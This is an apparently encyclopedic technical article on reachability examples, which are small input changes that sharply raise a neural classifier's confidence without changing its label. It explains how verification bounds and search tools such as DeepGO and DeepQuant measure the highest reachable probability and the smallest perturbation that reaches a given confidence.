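# Reachability Examples: How Far a Small Input Change Can Raise a Classifier's Confidence

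## What a reachability example is

A reachability example is a slightly altered input for which a neural network gives some class a much higher probability than a person would expect from such a small change. Suppose a network that classifies photographs of animals gives one picture a probability of 0.60 for "cat". Changing the brightness of the pixels by amounts almost too small to see raises that probability to 0.95. The predicted class is still "cat", so a test that checks only the predicted class would miss the change. But someone who reads the probability would now see a near-certain prediction instead of a weak guess, even though the picture looks the same.

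Xu, Ruan and Huang (2020) defined reachability examples in *Towards the Quantification of Safety Risks in Deep Neural Networks*. Their paper belongs to neural network verification, a field that tries to prove what a trained network can and cannot output.

### Scores, probabilities and distances

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. The classifiers in question are neural networks, long chains of simple numerical operations whose constants a training procedure has tuned on labelled examples. An image enters as a list of numbers, one or more per pixel, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. Near the end of the chain the network produces one raw score per class, called a logit. A last step, softmax, turns the scores z_1, …, z_m into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1:

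f_j(x) = exp(z_j) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_m))

For an input x, the network gives each class j a class probability f_j(x). It predicts the class with the highest class probability, and that probability is the network's confidence.

In the cat picture, scores of 2.0 for "cat", 1.3 for "dog" and 0.2 for "fox" would give probabilities of about 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. Scores of 4.0, 0.7 and 0.0 would give 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02. Softmax depends only on the gaps between scores, and does so exponentially, so a moderate shift in the scores is enough to raise "cat" from 0.60 to 0.95. Log-odds, log(p/(1−p)), undo the squeezing of probabilities near 0 and 1. On that scale "cat" goes from 0.41 to 2.94.

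Softmax makes a network's outputs add up to 1, but it does not guarantee that a network with a confidence of 0.95 is right 95 times in 100. Agreement between confidence and the frequency of right answers is called calibration, and its usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The ECE is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy across groups of test predictions with similar confidence, with each group weighted by its size. Suppose a network makes 1,000 predictions. On 600 of them its average confidence is 0.95 and its accuracy is 0.90; on the other 400 the figures are 0.60 and 0.58. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.038. Because the ECE is an average over ordinary test inputs, which include none of the altered images, it can be near zero even when every image in the test set has a reachability example very close to it.

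"Beside" needs a measure of distance. Researchers mostly use the L_p norms, which boil a change δ, with one entry δ_i per input number, down to a single size:

- L1 adds up the absolute changes |δ_i|.
- L2 is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- L∞ is the largest single change.

The norm ball of radius r around x is the set of all inputs within distance r of x. The choice of norm strongly affects which inputs the ball contains. In a 28 × 28 greyscale image, which has 784 pixels, turning one pixel from black to white is a change of size 1 under L1, L2 and L∞. Brightening every pixel by 0.1 is a change of size 0.1 under L∞, 2.8 under L2 and 78.4 under L1. An L2 ball of radius 1 around the original image therefore includes the image with one flipped pixel, a change anyone can see, but excludes the faintly brightened image.

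Most research on small input changes has dealt with adversarial examples. An adversarial example differs slightly from a correctly classified input, and a person would still put it in the same class, but the network puts it in another. In *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks*, Dutta, Jha and colleagues (2017) produced some by altering selected pixels in images of handwritten digits, so that their network classified a "0" as an "8" and a "1" as a "2". The cat picture is not an adversarial example because its label never changes.

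### The definition and its parts

Xu and colleagues file the reachability example under the heading "misalignment on rigidity of classification probability". Rigidity here means resistance: a class probability is rigid if small perturbations cannot raise it much. Misalignment arises when a person takes the probability to be more rigid than it is. In symbols, fix an input x, a class j, an increment ε and a norm ball around x. A perturbed input x̂ in that ball is a reachability example if

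f_j(x̂) ≥ f_j(x) + ε

and a person would have expected no input in the ball to reach that level. For the cat picture f_j(x) is 0.60, and any ε up to 0.35 makes the altered picture satisfy the inequality.

The inequality is relative because it starts from f_j(x). A probability of 0.95 is unremarkable by itself, but suspicious if a small input change raised it from 0.60. Since no probability exceeds 1, an image that starts at 0.93 has no reachability example for that class at any radius when ε is 0.10. The definition uses a plain difference of probabilities, even though equal differences can correspond to very different changes in odds. Going from 0.50 to 0.54 moves the odds from 1:1 to about 1.2:1, while going from 0.95 to 0.99 moves them from 19:1 to 99:1. Whoever runs the analysis chooses ε. A tiny ε would produce candidates around almost any image whose probability has room to rise, and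 a large one would produce hardly any.

Class j need not be the predicted class. If the probability of "dog" rises from 0.30 to 0.45 while "cat" falls to 0.50, the label stays "cat", but a system that raises an alarm whenever "dog" exceeds 0.40 will now raise one. If "dog" rises to 0.80, the label changes, and the same picture can be both a reachability example and an adversarial one. A perturbation that raises the predicted class's probability from 0.60 to 0.95 cannot change the label, because no other class can be more probable than one above one half.

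Any claim about a reachability example has to state the allowed perturbation. A larger ball contains every smaller ball around the same input, so widening it can only add inputs that satisfy the inequality. If the ball is wide enough, finding such an input is no longer surprising, since nobody expects the probability to stay the same when the picture becomes a different one.

The inequality alone cannot show whether a person would expect the rise in confidence. A handwritten digit could be a "3" or an "8" if its loops do not quite close. Darkening a few pixels closes them, which is a small change by most measures, and the probability of "8" may well jump by 0.35. The arithmetic is the same as for the cat picture, but there is no misalignment because anyone looking at the digit would expect the jump. When the change is invisible, it seems safe to assume that people expect the score to stay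 roughly where it was. This is still an assumption, because Xu and colleagues did not measure what people expect. Their formal treatment uses the pre-specified constant ε in place of a person's expectation.

A reachability example is harder to check than an adversarial example. People can check an adversarial example by looking at the altered picture and saying what it shows. For a reachability example, they would have to judge how high a small input change could raise the classifier's confidence, and most people have never had reason to form a view on that.

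### Why a table of decisions misses it

Xu and colleagues sort their other risks by comparing the network's decision with a person's. The network's decision on an input is the class with the highest probability, provided it leads the others by a large enough margin. Otherwise the decision is 0, meaning the network has no clear answer. The person's decision is also a class, or 0 for "cannot tell". The comparison starts from an input x on which the network and the person agree on a class, and then considers their decisions on a slightly perturbed x̂. Each can keep the original class, switch to another class, or decide 0, which makes nine combinations.

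| | Person: same class as for x | Person: cannot tell | Person: a different class |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Network: same class as for x** | no obvious error | adversarial example | invariant example |
| **Network: no clear answer** | uncertainty example | no obvious error | uncertainty example |
| **Network: a different class** | adversarial example | adversarial example | no obvious error |

The bottom left cell is the usual kind of adversarial example. The paper also uses the term for the two cells in the middle column where the network picks a class but the person cannot tell what the picture shows. An invariant example is the reverse of the usual adversarial example. For example, a few strokes turn a "1" into a "7" for any human reader, but the network still outputs "1".

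Of the risks it describes, the paper presents the uncertainty example as its own discovery. In these two cells, a person recognizes the picture easily, but the network gives no class a clearly higher probability than the rest. The paper's illustration is a car that drives itself most of the time and hands control back when its software has low confidence. If that happens in a scene that looks easy to the driver, the handover may come just when the driver has stopped paying attention.

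The bottom right cell is labeled "no obvious error" rather than "no error" because the network and the person have both changed their answers, but not necessarily to the same class. With more than two classes, the network may have changed to "3" and the person to "8".

The cat picture belongs in the top left cell of the table, "no obvious error", because both the network and the person still classify it as "cat". Perturbations that had no effect are in the same cell. The table can't distinguish them from the cat picture because the network's decision includes only the winning class, not its probability. The person in this scheme gives no probability either, only a class or a 0. The paper therefore needs a separate definition for the reachability example, one that uses a human expectation about a probability instead of a human label.

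Whether the perturbation changes the network's decision depends partly on the margin required for a clear answer. At the start, "cat" leads "dog" by 0.60 to 0.30. If the required margin is 0.20, the network's answer is already "cat", and the jump to 0.95 doesn't change it. If the margin is 0.40, the network starts with no clear answer and the perturbation gives it one. The table doesn't include that case either, because it covers only inputs on which the network and the person initially agreed on a class. The definition of a reachability example covers both cases because it doesn't depend on the label.

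### Where the idea came from, and where the term went

Xu and colleagues listed the reachability example among the known risks and credited two earlier papers. Both papers compute the range of outputs a network can produce from a given set of inputs, but neither uses the phrase "reachability example".

The earlier of the two papers, by Dutta and colleagues, describes SHERLOCK, software that takes a region of inputs and returns an interval containing every output the network can give there, tight to within a chosen tolerance. For handwritten digits, they removed the softmax step and worked on the raw scores. In one test they took an image of a "5", allowed changes to a block of 5 × 10 pixels in the top left corner, and found that the score for "5" stayed between 9.62 and 13.4 while no other score rose above 5.71, so no such change can alter the label. They did not convert the scores into probabilities,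 but putting the worst ends of their intervals into softmax shows that the probability of "5" cannot fall below about 0.96, and that "3", the strongest rival, cannot rise above about 0.02. An upper limit like the one on "3" rules out a reachability example.

Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018), in *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, included softmax in their analysis and so obtained ranges for the class probability itself. One of their networks gave a 14 × 14 image of a "0" a confidence of 99.95%. They let eight chosen pixels take any value from 0 to 1, so the change covered a small area but could be large within it. They computed a range of 74.36% to 99.98%, with an error tolerance of 0.05. They were interested in the lower end, because a "0" that keeps well over half the probability keeps its label. The confidence had almost no room to rise, since it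 started 0.05 points below the maximum. For another network and an image of a "9", the range was 1.8% to 100.0%. They also used the width of the range to measure robustness, with a narrower range meaning a more robust network. This measure is close to rigidity, but it counts falls in confidence as well as rises.

Neither method uses human expectations. Dutta and colleagues mention "user-expected properties" once, in their abstract, as the general reason for verifying networks. Ruan and colleagues write that certification would help to gain users' trust. Neither paper compares a computed range with the range anyone expected. Human expectation first appears in the 2020 definition, but Xu and colleagues did not test it. Their reachability experiments used small networks with two to five inputs and compared their tool's running time with that of other tools, including SHERLOCK. The inputs were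 plain numbers rather than pictures, so people would have no expectations about them for the result to contradict.

The term seems to be little used outside its authors' own work, and "reachability" has other meanings. In verification the word usually names a yes-or-no problem. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022) describes this problem as deciding whether any input in a specified set of valid inputs leads to an output in a specified set of valid outputs. Finding an x̂ that satisfies Xu and colleagues' inequality fits this pattern, again with no reference to a person. The input set is the norm ball, and the output set contains all outputs with f_j at or above f_j(x) + ε.

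*Optimized Instance Alteration for Explaining and Assessing Robustness of Classifiers* (2026) uses "reachability" differently, to mean how many other classes an alteration can push inputs into within a fixed budget of change. The paper's reachability score for a convolutional network, the standard type for images, rose from 0.280 at the smallest budget to 0.737 at the next. For a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, it rose from 0.006 to 0.016. The score counts changes of label, so the cat picture would not add to it.

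Work closer to the original sense mostly goes by other names. Researchers still compute output ranges, now under the name output range analysis. For example, *A simple algorithm for output range analysis for deep neural networks* (2024) presents a method that makes no assumptions about a network's internal architecture. Proving that a probability cannot exceed a given limit is called confidence certification, and deliberate attempts to raise the probability are called overconfidence attacks.

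## How the highest reachable probability relates to the robustness radius

To measure how far a class probability can rise near an input x, one can either fix the size of the perturbation and find the highest reachable probability, or fix the probability and find the smallest perturbation that reaches it.

The peak probability M_j(r) is the highest value that f_j takes anywhere in the norm ball of radius r around x:

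M_j(r) = max { f_j(x̂) : ‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ r }

The reach radius ρ_j(τ) is the size of the smallest perturbation that lifts f_j to a threshold τ or above:

ρ_j(τ) = min { ‖x̂ − x‖ : f_j(x̂) ≥ τ }

If pixels must stay between 0 and 1, both definitions cover only images within that range. The reach radius is zero when x already has a probability of τ or more, and infinite when no input reaches τ.

The reach radius ρ_j(τ) is at most r exactly when the highest reachable probability M_j(r) is at least τ. If ρ_j(τ) ≤ r, then some input in the ball of radius r around x has a probability of at least τ, so the maximum over the ball is at least τ too. Conversely, suppose M_j(r) ≥ τ. The network's output varies continuously with its input, and the ball is closed and bounded, so some input in the ball attains the maximum. That input lies within r of x and has a probability of at least τ, so the smallest perturbation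 that reaches τ is no larger than r.

Ruan and colleagues point out that a continuous output takes every value between its lowest and its highest. So if the probability at x is below τ, the probability at the reach radius is exactly τ.

People who search for adversarial examples face the same two problems, but their goal is a wrong label rather than a high probability. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) contrasts maximum-confidence attacks, which look for the most confident mistake within a fixed perturbation size, with minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest perturbation that causes a mistake. *AttackBench* (2024) makes the same distinction between fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks.

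A bound on one quantity gives a bound on the other. Suppose a search finds a perturbation of size 0.05 that raises "cat" to 0.97. Then M_cat(0.05) is at least 0.97 and ρ_cat(0.97) is at most 0.05, though a better search might improve both bounds. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, make this point about labels, where any distance an attack returns is only an upper bound on the true smallest one. A proof gives bounds in the opposite direction. If someone proves that M_cat(0.05) is below 0.90, then ρ_cat(0.90) must be greater than 0.05.

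A procedure that can decide whether M_j(r) ≥ τ for any r can also find the reach radius by bisection. The search starts with the interval from 0 to 1, tests the midpoint, keeps the half that contains the answer, and repeats. Ten tests narrow the interval to less than 0.001. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues use a parallel version of this search to find the largest perturbation that provably leaves a label correct. Some of their tests run out of time or memory, which leaves a wider interval instead of a single number.

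M_j(r) never decreases as r grows, but comparing networks at a single radius can mislead. Within a radius of 0.02, one network's probability for class j might rise from 0.60 to 0.69 and another's from 0.70 to 0.74. Within a radius of 0.1, they might reach 0.92 and 0.86, which reverses their order. Scionis and colleagues found such reversals in label robustness. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, changing the perturbation size moved 17 defended networks by at least five places in the ranking under L2.

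### Which threshold, and a sign error

The definition of a reachability example uses a relative threshold, so the ball of radius r can contain such an example for class j only if M_j(r) ≥ f_j(x) + ε. In terms of distance, this means ρ_j(f_j(x) + ε) ≤ r.

*Towards the Quantification of Safety Risks in Deep Neural Networks* switches to a fixed threshold when it turns from definitions to calculation. The paper expresses each risk through a safety property s(x), a number that depends on the network's outputs, with the convention that s(x) < 0 signals a risk. For reachability and a class l it gives

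s_R(x)(l) = f_l(x) − ε

where ε is now a level between 0 and 1 instead of an increment.

The sign of this expression is also wrong. It is negative when f_l(x) is below ε, so it flags low probabilities. Take ε = 0.90 and the cat picture from the previous section. The original, at 0.60, scores −0.30 and counts as a risk, while the altered picture, at 0.95, scores +0.05 and counts as safe. The correct form for a threshold τ is

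s(x) = τ − f_l(x)

which gives +0.30 for the original and −0.05 for the altered picture. To recover the relative threshold, set τ to the original picture's probability plus ε and keep it there while x ranges over the ball. (An input that lands exactly on τ scores zero and escapes the flag, though the definition would count it. That hardly matters in practice.)

The paper offers the printed expression for reachability, which it defines as a rise in confidence. But the expression would make sense as a requirement that the probability of class l never fall below ε, which someone worried about sudden losses of confidence might want.

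The slip probably did no harm to the paper's reachability experiments, which only compared running times, but it would matter to anyone who used the printed formula to get a safe radius. The paper's method divides s(x) by the Lipschitz metric Q, the fastest rate at which s changes between x and any other point of the ball. Q is the same for both expressions because it uses absolute differences, but the numerator changes sign. With a threshold of 0.95, the numerator for the cat picture is −0.35 under the printed formula, which gives a meaningless negative radius, and +0.35 under the corrected one.

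Fixed and relative thresholds suit different purposes. A clinic that sends a scan to a doctor unless the network's confidence is at least 0.95 needs ρ_j(0.95), whatever the scan's initial confidence. Someone who wants to know whether the score is stable needs a relative threshold, because a scan that starts at 0.96 has a reach radius of zero for 0.95 regardless of how stable its score is.

### Changing the label and reaching a probability

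The robustness radius is the largest distance within which no perturbation changes the predicted class. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) poses it as a minimization over perturbations, where the solution is the smallest one at which some other class's score matches the originally predicted class's. Let d_j be the size of the smallest perturbation that makes j the predicted label, counting a tie for first place as a win for j. The robustness radius is then the smallest d_j among the classes that the network doesn't currently predict, though whether the label changes at exactly that distance depends on how ties are broken.

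With m classes, d_j lies between two reach radii:

ρ_j(1/m) ≤ d_j ≤ ρ_j(1/2)

The lower bound holds because the largest of m probabilities that add up to 1 is at least 1/m. A perturbation that makes j the most probable class therefore raises f_j to at least 1/m, so its size is at least ρ_j(1/m).

The size of the smallest perturbation that raises f_j to 1/2 is an upper bound on d_j. After that perturbation, the other classes' probabilities sum to at most 1/2, so none can exceed f_j and j is the predicted label. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) use the same fact in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, where they note that a class with an average score above one half must be the prediction.

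When m = 2, both thresholds are 1/2 and the two bounds coincide, so the distance to a change of label is itself a reach radius. With more classes, there is a gap between the bounds. If a perturbation changes the cat picture's probabilities to 0.40 for "cat", 0.41 for "dog" and 0.19 for "fox", the label becomes "dog" with a probability between 1/3 and 1/2. With 1,000 classes, the most likely label can in principle have a probability barely above 0.001.

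Someone who can compute reach radii can therefore bracket the robustness radius by taking the smallest value of each bound over all rival classes. But knowing the robustness radius gives only loose limits on the reachable probabilities. If the robustness radius is R, no rival class's probability can exceed 1/2 within distance R, and the predicted class's probability can't fall below 1/m. The unchanged label gives no upper bound below 1 on the predicted class's probability.

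### What a label certificate leaves open

A tiny network shows that a small input change can greatly raise a classifier's confidence even when the robustness radius is infinite. The network has one input number u, currently 0, and two classes. Its log-odds for "cat" are 0.405 + 100 × max(0, u), where max(0, u) is a ReLU, one of the most common building blocks of neural networks. At u = 0 the probability of "cat" is 0.60. Lowering u leaves this probability unchanged and raising u increases it, so the label never changes and the robustness radius is infinite. Raising u to only 0.026 brings the probability to 0.95.

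The version with max has a perfectly robust label but almost no confidence rigidity. Replacing max with min reverses both properties. The log-odds become 0.405 + 100 × min(0, u), so the label flips just below u = −0.004, but no perturbation, however large, can raise the probability of "cat" above 0.60.

A label certificate is a proof that no perturbation in a given ball changes the predicted class. The version with max has such a certificate for every radius, but none of them limits its confidence. Temperature scaling also changes confidence without invalidating any label certificate, because it divides all raw scores by one constant, which leaves every label the same.

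In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) define a certificate that covers only the predicted class, not the model's confidence. They rightly warn that a certificate shows a prediction to be stable, not correct. But they add that if a model is confidently wrong, the certificate guarantees only that it "remains confidently wrong" nearby, when their definition guarantees only that it remains wrong.

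Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026) write in *CalCErt* that existing certification methods deal almost exclusively with the predicted class, and that a model may stay correct "while becoming arbitrarily over- or under-confident". Kumar and colleagues describe how one popular method, randomized smoothing, discards information about confidence. It adds random noise to many copies of an input and counts how often the network predicts each class. In the usual form of the method, a copy on which the network gives "cat" 51% counts as much as one on which it gives "cat" 99%. If the network predicts "cat" for 95% of the copies, the certified radius is large, even if its confidence was low on all of them.

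The confidence of real image classifiers can also shift greatly without a change of label. In *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) searched for perturbations that change the confidence but keep the predicted class. Their method extends an attack from *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (2021). They tested ResNet50 on ImageNet with perturbations of at most 2/255. Raising the confidence in the predicted labels left the accuracy unchanged but increased the calibration error from 3.70% to 23.72%. They measured this error with a version of the ECE that puts the same number of predictions in each group.

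The same attack on a different network and CIFAR-10 raised the error only from 3.06% to 5.19%, even though it allowed perturbations of up to 8/255. This may be because most confidences there were already close to 1 and had little room to rise. These figures are averages over many images, so they don't give M_j(r) for any single image. The attack also required the label to hold only at the perturbed image it found, whereas a certificate requires it to hold everywhere in the ball. The toy network with max shows that even this stronger condition would not cap the confidence.

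Emde and colleagues therefore treat the two guarantees as separate assumptions. The first is that the predicted class stays the same within the radius, and the second is that the confidence stays between stated lower and upper limits. For the predicted class, the upper limit is an upper bound on M_j(r).

### A bound from the log-odds

Limits on M_j(r) are easier to derive on the log-odds scale. Dividing f_j by 1 − f_j cancels the denominator of the softmax formula:

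f_j / (1 − f_j) = exp(z_j) / Σ_{k≠j} exp(z_k)

Taking logarithms gives the log-odds of class j, written g_j(x) here:

g_j(x) = z_j − log Σ_{k≠j} exp(z_k)

For the cat picture, with scores of 2.0, 1.3 and 0.2, this is 2.0 − log(3.67 + 1.22), or about 0.41.

Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, use this identity to make softmax manageable for verification software. They note that the logarithm of a sum of exponentials is at least the largest term's score, and at most that score plus the logarithm of the number of terms. Here there are m − 1 rivals. If class j leads its strongest rival by a, its log-odds therefore lie between a − log(m − 1) and a. (Their printed lower bound on softmax adds log(m − 1) where it should subtract it. The error bound they go on to state fits the subtraction.)

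At the point where the label changes to j, the lead a is zero, so the log-odds of j lie between −log(m − 1) and 0. These are the log-odds of the probabilities 1/m and 1/2, which gives a second proof of the bounds on d_j.

The same inequality shows that, when there are many classes, a given lead is compatible with a wide range of confidences. Suppose a class leads its strongest rival by 1.10 in a ten-class problem. If all nine rivals have equal scores, its probability is 0.25. If eight of them have scores too low to matter, its probability is 0.75. A perturbation that lowers those eight scores could therefore raise the confidence from 0.25 to 0.75 without changing the lead.

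Now suppose that g_j changes by at most L per unit of distance. A perturbation of size r can then raise the log-odds to at most g_j(x) + Lr. To reach the probability τ, the log-odds have to climb from g_j(x) to log(τ/(1 − τ)), which takes a distance of at least the climb divided by L:

ρ_j(τ) ≥ (log(τ/(1 − τ)) − g_j(x)) / L

Solving for the probability instead gives the matching limit on the peak:

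M_j(r) ≤ 1 / (1 + exp(−(g_j(x) + Lr)))

L has to hold everywhere in some ball around x, but it need not hold outside the ball if the result is only used inside it. Fillioux and colleagues instead estimate the slope of the confidence from its gradient at x alone, and multiply that by the radius. In the toy network with max, the gradient at u = −0.01 is zero, so this estimate predicts no change in confidence at any distance, but a move of 0.036 raises the probability from 0.60 to 0.95.

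A suitable L may already be available. Hein and Andriushchenko bound the distance to a change of label by dividing the gap between two classes' scores by the steepest slope of that gap in the surrounding ball. The slope of g_j is a weighted average of the slopes of the differences z_j − z_k, where each rival class k is weighted by its share of the rivals' total probability. An average can't exceed its largest member, so the largest slope among those differences can serve as L. Anyone who has computed these slopes for the predicted class can therefore bound its confidence without computing any more slopes, although the label certificate alone doesn't provide that bound.

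For some networks, L is known in advance. Brau and colleagues describe networks designed so that the vector of scores moves by at most one unit per unit of input distance. Under L2, the difference between two scores then changes by at most √2 per unit, so L = √2 works for every class and every input.

The log-odds scale suits such bounds because the slope of softmax varies with the probability. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) gives the rate at which a class probability s changes with its own score as s(1 − s), which is 0.25 at a probability of 0.50, about 0.048 at 0.95 and about 0.010 at 0.99. A single slope limit on the probability must hold at 0.50, where the slope is greatest, so it greatly overstates how fast the probability can grow near 1.

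### A linear classifier under L∞

For a linear classifier with two classes, all of these quantities can be computed exactly. Let the log-odds of "cat" be w·x + b, a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. Suppose the log-odds for the picture are 0.405, which corresponds to a probability of 0.60, and the absolute values of the weights add up to 20.

Under L∞, every pixel may move by up to r. To raise the score as much as possible, move each pixel up by r where its weight is positive and down by r where it is negative. A pixel with weight w_i then contributes r|w_i|, and together they contribute 20r. No other perturbation in the ball can do better, so L is 20 and the bound on ρ_j is exact, as long as no pixel hits 0 or 1 on the way. Hein and Andriushchenko show that their label bound is exact for linear classifiers too. The peak probability is

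M(r) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(0.405 + 20r)))

and the distances follow by dividing the required change in log-odds by 20.

| Target | Log-odds of "cat" at target | Change from 0.405 | Smallest L∞ perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label flips ("cat" falls to 0.50) | 0 | −0.405 | 0.020 |
| "Cat" rises to 0.70 | 0.847 | +0.442 | 0.022 |
| "Cat" rises to 0.95 | 2.944 | +2.539 | 0.127 |
| "Cat" rises to 0.99 | 4.595 | +4.190 | 0.210 |

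M(0.1) is 0.917, so a ball of radius 0.1 contains inputs that satisfy the inequality for ε = 0.30, which requires 0.90, but none for ε = 0.35, which requires 0.95. A slope limit on the probability itself would give a much looser bound. The steepest possible slope is 20 × 0.25 = 5 per unit of distance, which gives M(0.1) ≤ 0.60 + 0.50 = 1.10. This bound is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

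In this example, the label flips at about a sixth of the distance needed to raise the probability of "cat" to 0.95. Within the robustness radius, that probability can rise only to 0.69. A label certificate also limits the confidence here because a linear score rises as fast in one direction as it falls in the opposite direction, which was not true of the toy network with max.

Even with a linear score, which of the two distances is smaller depends on the starting point. The same classifier gives another picture a probability of 0.90, or log-odds of 2.197. The label flips at a distance of 0.110, but the probability reaches 0.95 at 0.037, a third of that distance. A test for label changes within a radius of 0.1 would find none, though the classifier's confidence can rise to 0.985 within that radius. The perturbation needed for a given rise also depends on the starting point. Raising the probability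 by 0.10 takes a perturbation of 0.022 from 0.60, but 0.060 from 0.85.

A perturbation of 0.127 is about 32 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image, which anyone would notice. For the cat picture to reach 0.95 within two steps, the absolute weights would have to add up to about 324. Larger images can reach such a sum with small weights, because the sum grows with the number of pixels. In a 28 × 28 greyscale image, a sum of 20 means an average absolute weight of 0.026. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 input numbers. With the same average weight, the sum would be about 3,840, and changing each number by about a sixth of a brightness step would raise the probability from 0.60 to 0.95.

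## Estimating the radius from how fast the probability changes

The log-odds bound in the previous section requires a limit on how fast the log-odds can change per unit of distance. This limit is a sum of weights for a linear classifier but is hard to compute for a deep network, so two tools estimate rates of change by running the network on many inputs and comparing the outputs. Ruan and colleagues built DeepGO, which searches for the highest or lowest output in a region, and Xu and colleagues built DeepQuant, which searches for a radius within which the output stays on the safe side of a threshold.

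### Lipschitz continuity

A function w is Lipschitz continuous if some constant K satisfies

|w(x) − w(y)| ≤ K‖x − y‖

for every pair of inputs x and y. Such a K is a Lipschitz constant of w. If a class probability has K = 5 and equals 0.60 at x, then it lies between 0.50 and 0.70 everywhere within 0.02 of x. Any number larger than K is also a Lipschitz constant, so the smallest one is the most useful. A local Lipschitz constant has to satisfy the inequality only within a given region, and can be much smaller than a global one.

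When layers are chained, their constants multiply. If one layer stretches distances by a factor of at most 3 and the next by at most 2, together they stretch them by at most 6. Ruan and colleagues use this to show that networks built from common layers, including those that end in softmax, are Lipschitz continuous. Among the standard layers, Brau and colleagues exclude only attention layers, the main component of transformers.

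The constant that Ruan and colleagues give for softmax contains an error, because their formula uses the raw scores where it should use the output probabilities. With two classes whose scores both stay within 0.1 of zero, the formula gives at most 0.11, but the true slope of a class probability with respect to its own score is about 0.25. A correct replacement is Nair's Lipschitz constant of 1/2, which holds for softmax as a whole under every L_p norm.

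### How DeepGO closes in on the peak

DeepGO searches for the lowest value of a function w. To find the peak of a probability f_j, we can set w = 1 − f_j. The lowest value of w is then 1 minus the peak.

Take a single input number u that can vary between a and b. Once DeepGO has run the network at a point y, it knows w(y), and the Lipschitz inequality gives a lower bound everywhere else:

w(u) ≥ w(y) − K|u − y|

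Drawn as a graph, this bound is a tent with its tip at y and sides of slope K. With several evaluated points there are several tents, and the highest of them at each u is the best available bound. Together they form a sawtooth line that touches the graph of w at the evaluated points and lies on or below it everywhere else. Between two neighbouring points y₁ and y₂, the sawtooth is lowest where their tents cross, at

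u = (y₁ + y₂)/2 − (w(y₂) − w(y₁))/(2K)

and its height there is

z = (w(y₁) + w(y₂))/2 − K(y₂ − y₁)/2

The lowest z over all the intervals is a lower bound on the minimum of w, and the lowest w(y) found so far is an upper bound. DeepGO next runs the network at the crossing point with the lowest z, because running it at any other crossing point would not raise the lower bound. The new point replaces one deep notch in the sawtooth with two shallower ones. The search stops when the gap between the two bounds is no larger than a chosen tolerance.

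In the linear classifier from the previous section, moving all the pixels together by an amount u in the direction that raises the probability of "cat" fastest gives log-odds of 0.405 + 20u. For u between 0 and 0.1, the slope of the probability is at most 4.8, so K = 5 is a valid constant.

| Runs so far | New points u | "Cat" at the new points | Highest value found | Upper bound on the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
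| 2 | 0 and 0.1 | 0.600 and 0.917 | 0.917 | 1.009 |
| 3 | 0.082 | 0.885 | 0.917 | 0.947 |
| 5 | 0.094 and 0.069 | 0.908 and 0.857 | 0.917 | 0.927 |

After five runs, the peak must lie between 0.917 and 0.927. The last step takes two runs because the notches on either side of a new point are always equally deep, and the bound cannot improve until both are replaced. Ruan and colleagues prove that the gap shrinks to zero as the runs continue. While the gap exceeds the tolerance, each new point raises the notch it replaces by more than half the tolerance.

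For two inputs, DeepGO nests one search inside another. The outer search varies the first input, and the function it searches is the lowest w over all values of the second input. Computing each value of that function takes a complete inner search over the second input. With n inputs there are n levels of search. Errors add up across the levels, but the number of runs multiplies, so if every search took 20 runs, two inputs would take 400, five would take 3.2 million and eight would take about 26 billion. Ruan and colleagues reduce the number of runs with an adaptive version that compares all the unfinished searches and continues the most promising one.

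The number of runs depends on how many inputs may change, not on how many neurons the network has. Ruan and colleagues present this as DeepGO's main advantage over tools that translate every neuron into a constraint, and they tested DeepGO on networks of up to 19 layers. But an image has many inputs, and the digit tests described earlier let only eight of them change.

### A guarantee that holds in the limit

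All of this assumes that K is a true Lipschitz constant. A value much larger than necessary makes the sawtooth deep and the search slow, so the practical version of DeepGO estimates K during the search. It takes the steepest slope between neighbouring evaluated points and multiplies it by a factor η greater than 1. Ruan and colleagues argue that the search still converges, because the estimate ends up above the steepest true slope once the points fill the interval.

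The search normally stops long before that. If K is too small, the sawtooth can cross the graph of w, and the gap appears to close too early. Suppose a network's log-odds for "cat" are 0.405 everywhere except between u = 0.06 and u = 0.08, where they rise to 3.405 at the midpoint and fall back again. Three ReLUs are enough to build such a spike. DeepGO first evaluates the ends of the interval, 0 and 0.1, and finds a probability of 0.60 at both. The estimated slope is zero, so the sawtooth is flat and the gap is zero. Under the rule as written, the search ends with a peak of 0.60, although the true peak is 0.97. A programmer could set a minimum K, but no minimum is large enough for every network.

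The "provable guarantees" in the DeepGO paper's title therefore apply to the final interval if K is proven, but only in the limit of infinitely many points if K is estimated.

### DeepQuant's safe radius

DeepQuant estimates a distance instead of a peak. It starts from the safety property s(x) described in the previous section, whose corrected form for a threshold τ is τ − f_l(x), the room left below the threshold. The tool then looks for the fastest rate at which s changes between x and any other point in a ball of radius d:

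Q = sup |s(x) − s(x̂)| / ‖x − x̂‖, over all x̂ in the ball

"Sup" means the smallest number that none of these rates exceeds. Q is never larger than the local Lipschitz constant, because Q covers only pairs that include x, while the constant covers all pairs.

In their main theorem, Xu and colleagues prove that s stays at or above zero throughout the ball of radius s(x)/Q around x, provided that this radius is at most d. As in the log-odds bound, a perturbation of size t can lower s by at most Qt, which is no more than s(x) if t is at most s(x)/Q. The radius cannot exceed d because Q was measured only within distance d of x. Xu and colleagues state the theorem for changes of label, but the proof works for any s that is positive at x, including the one for reachability.

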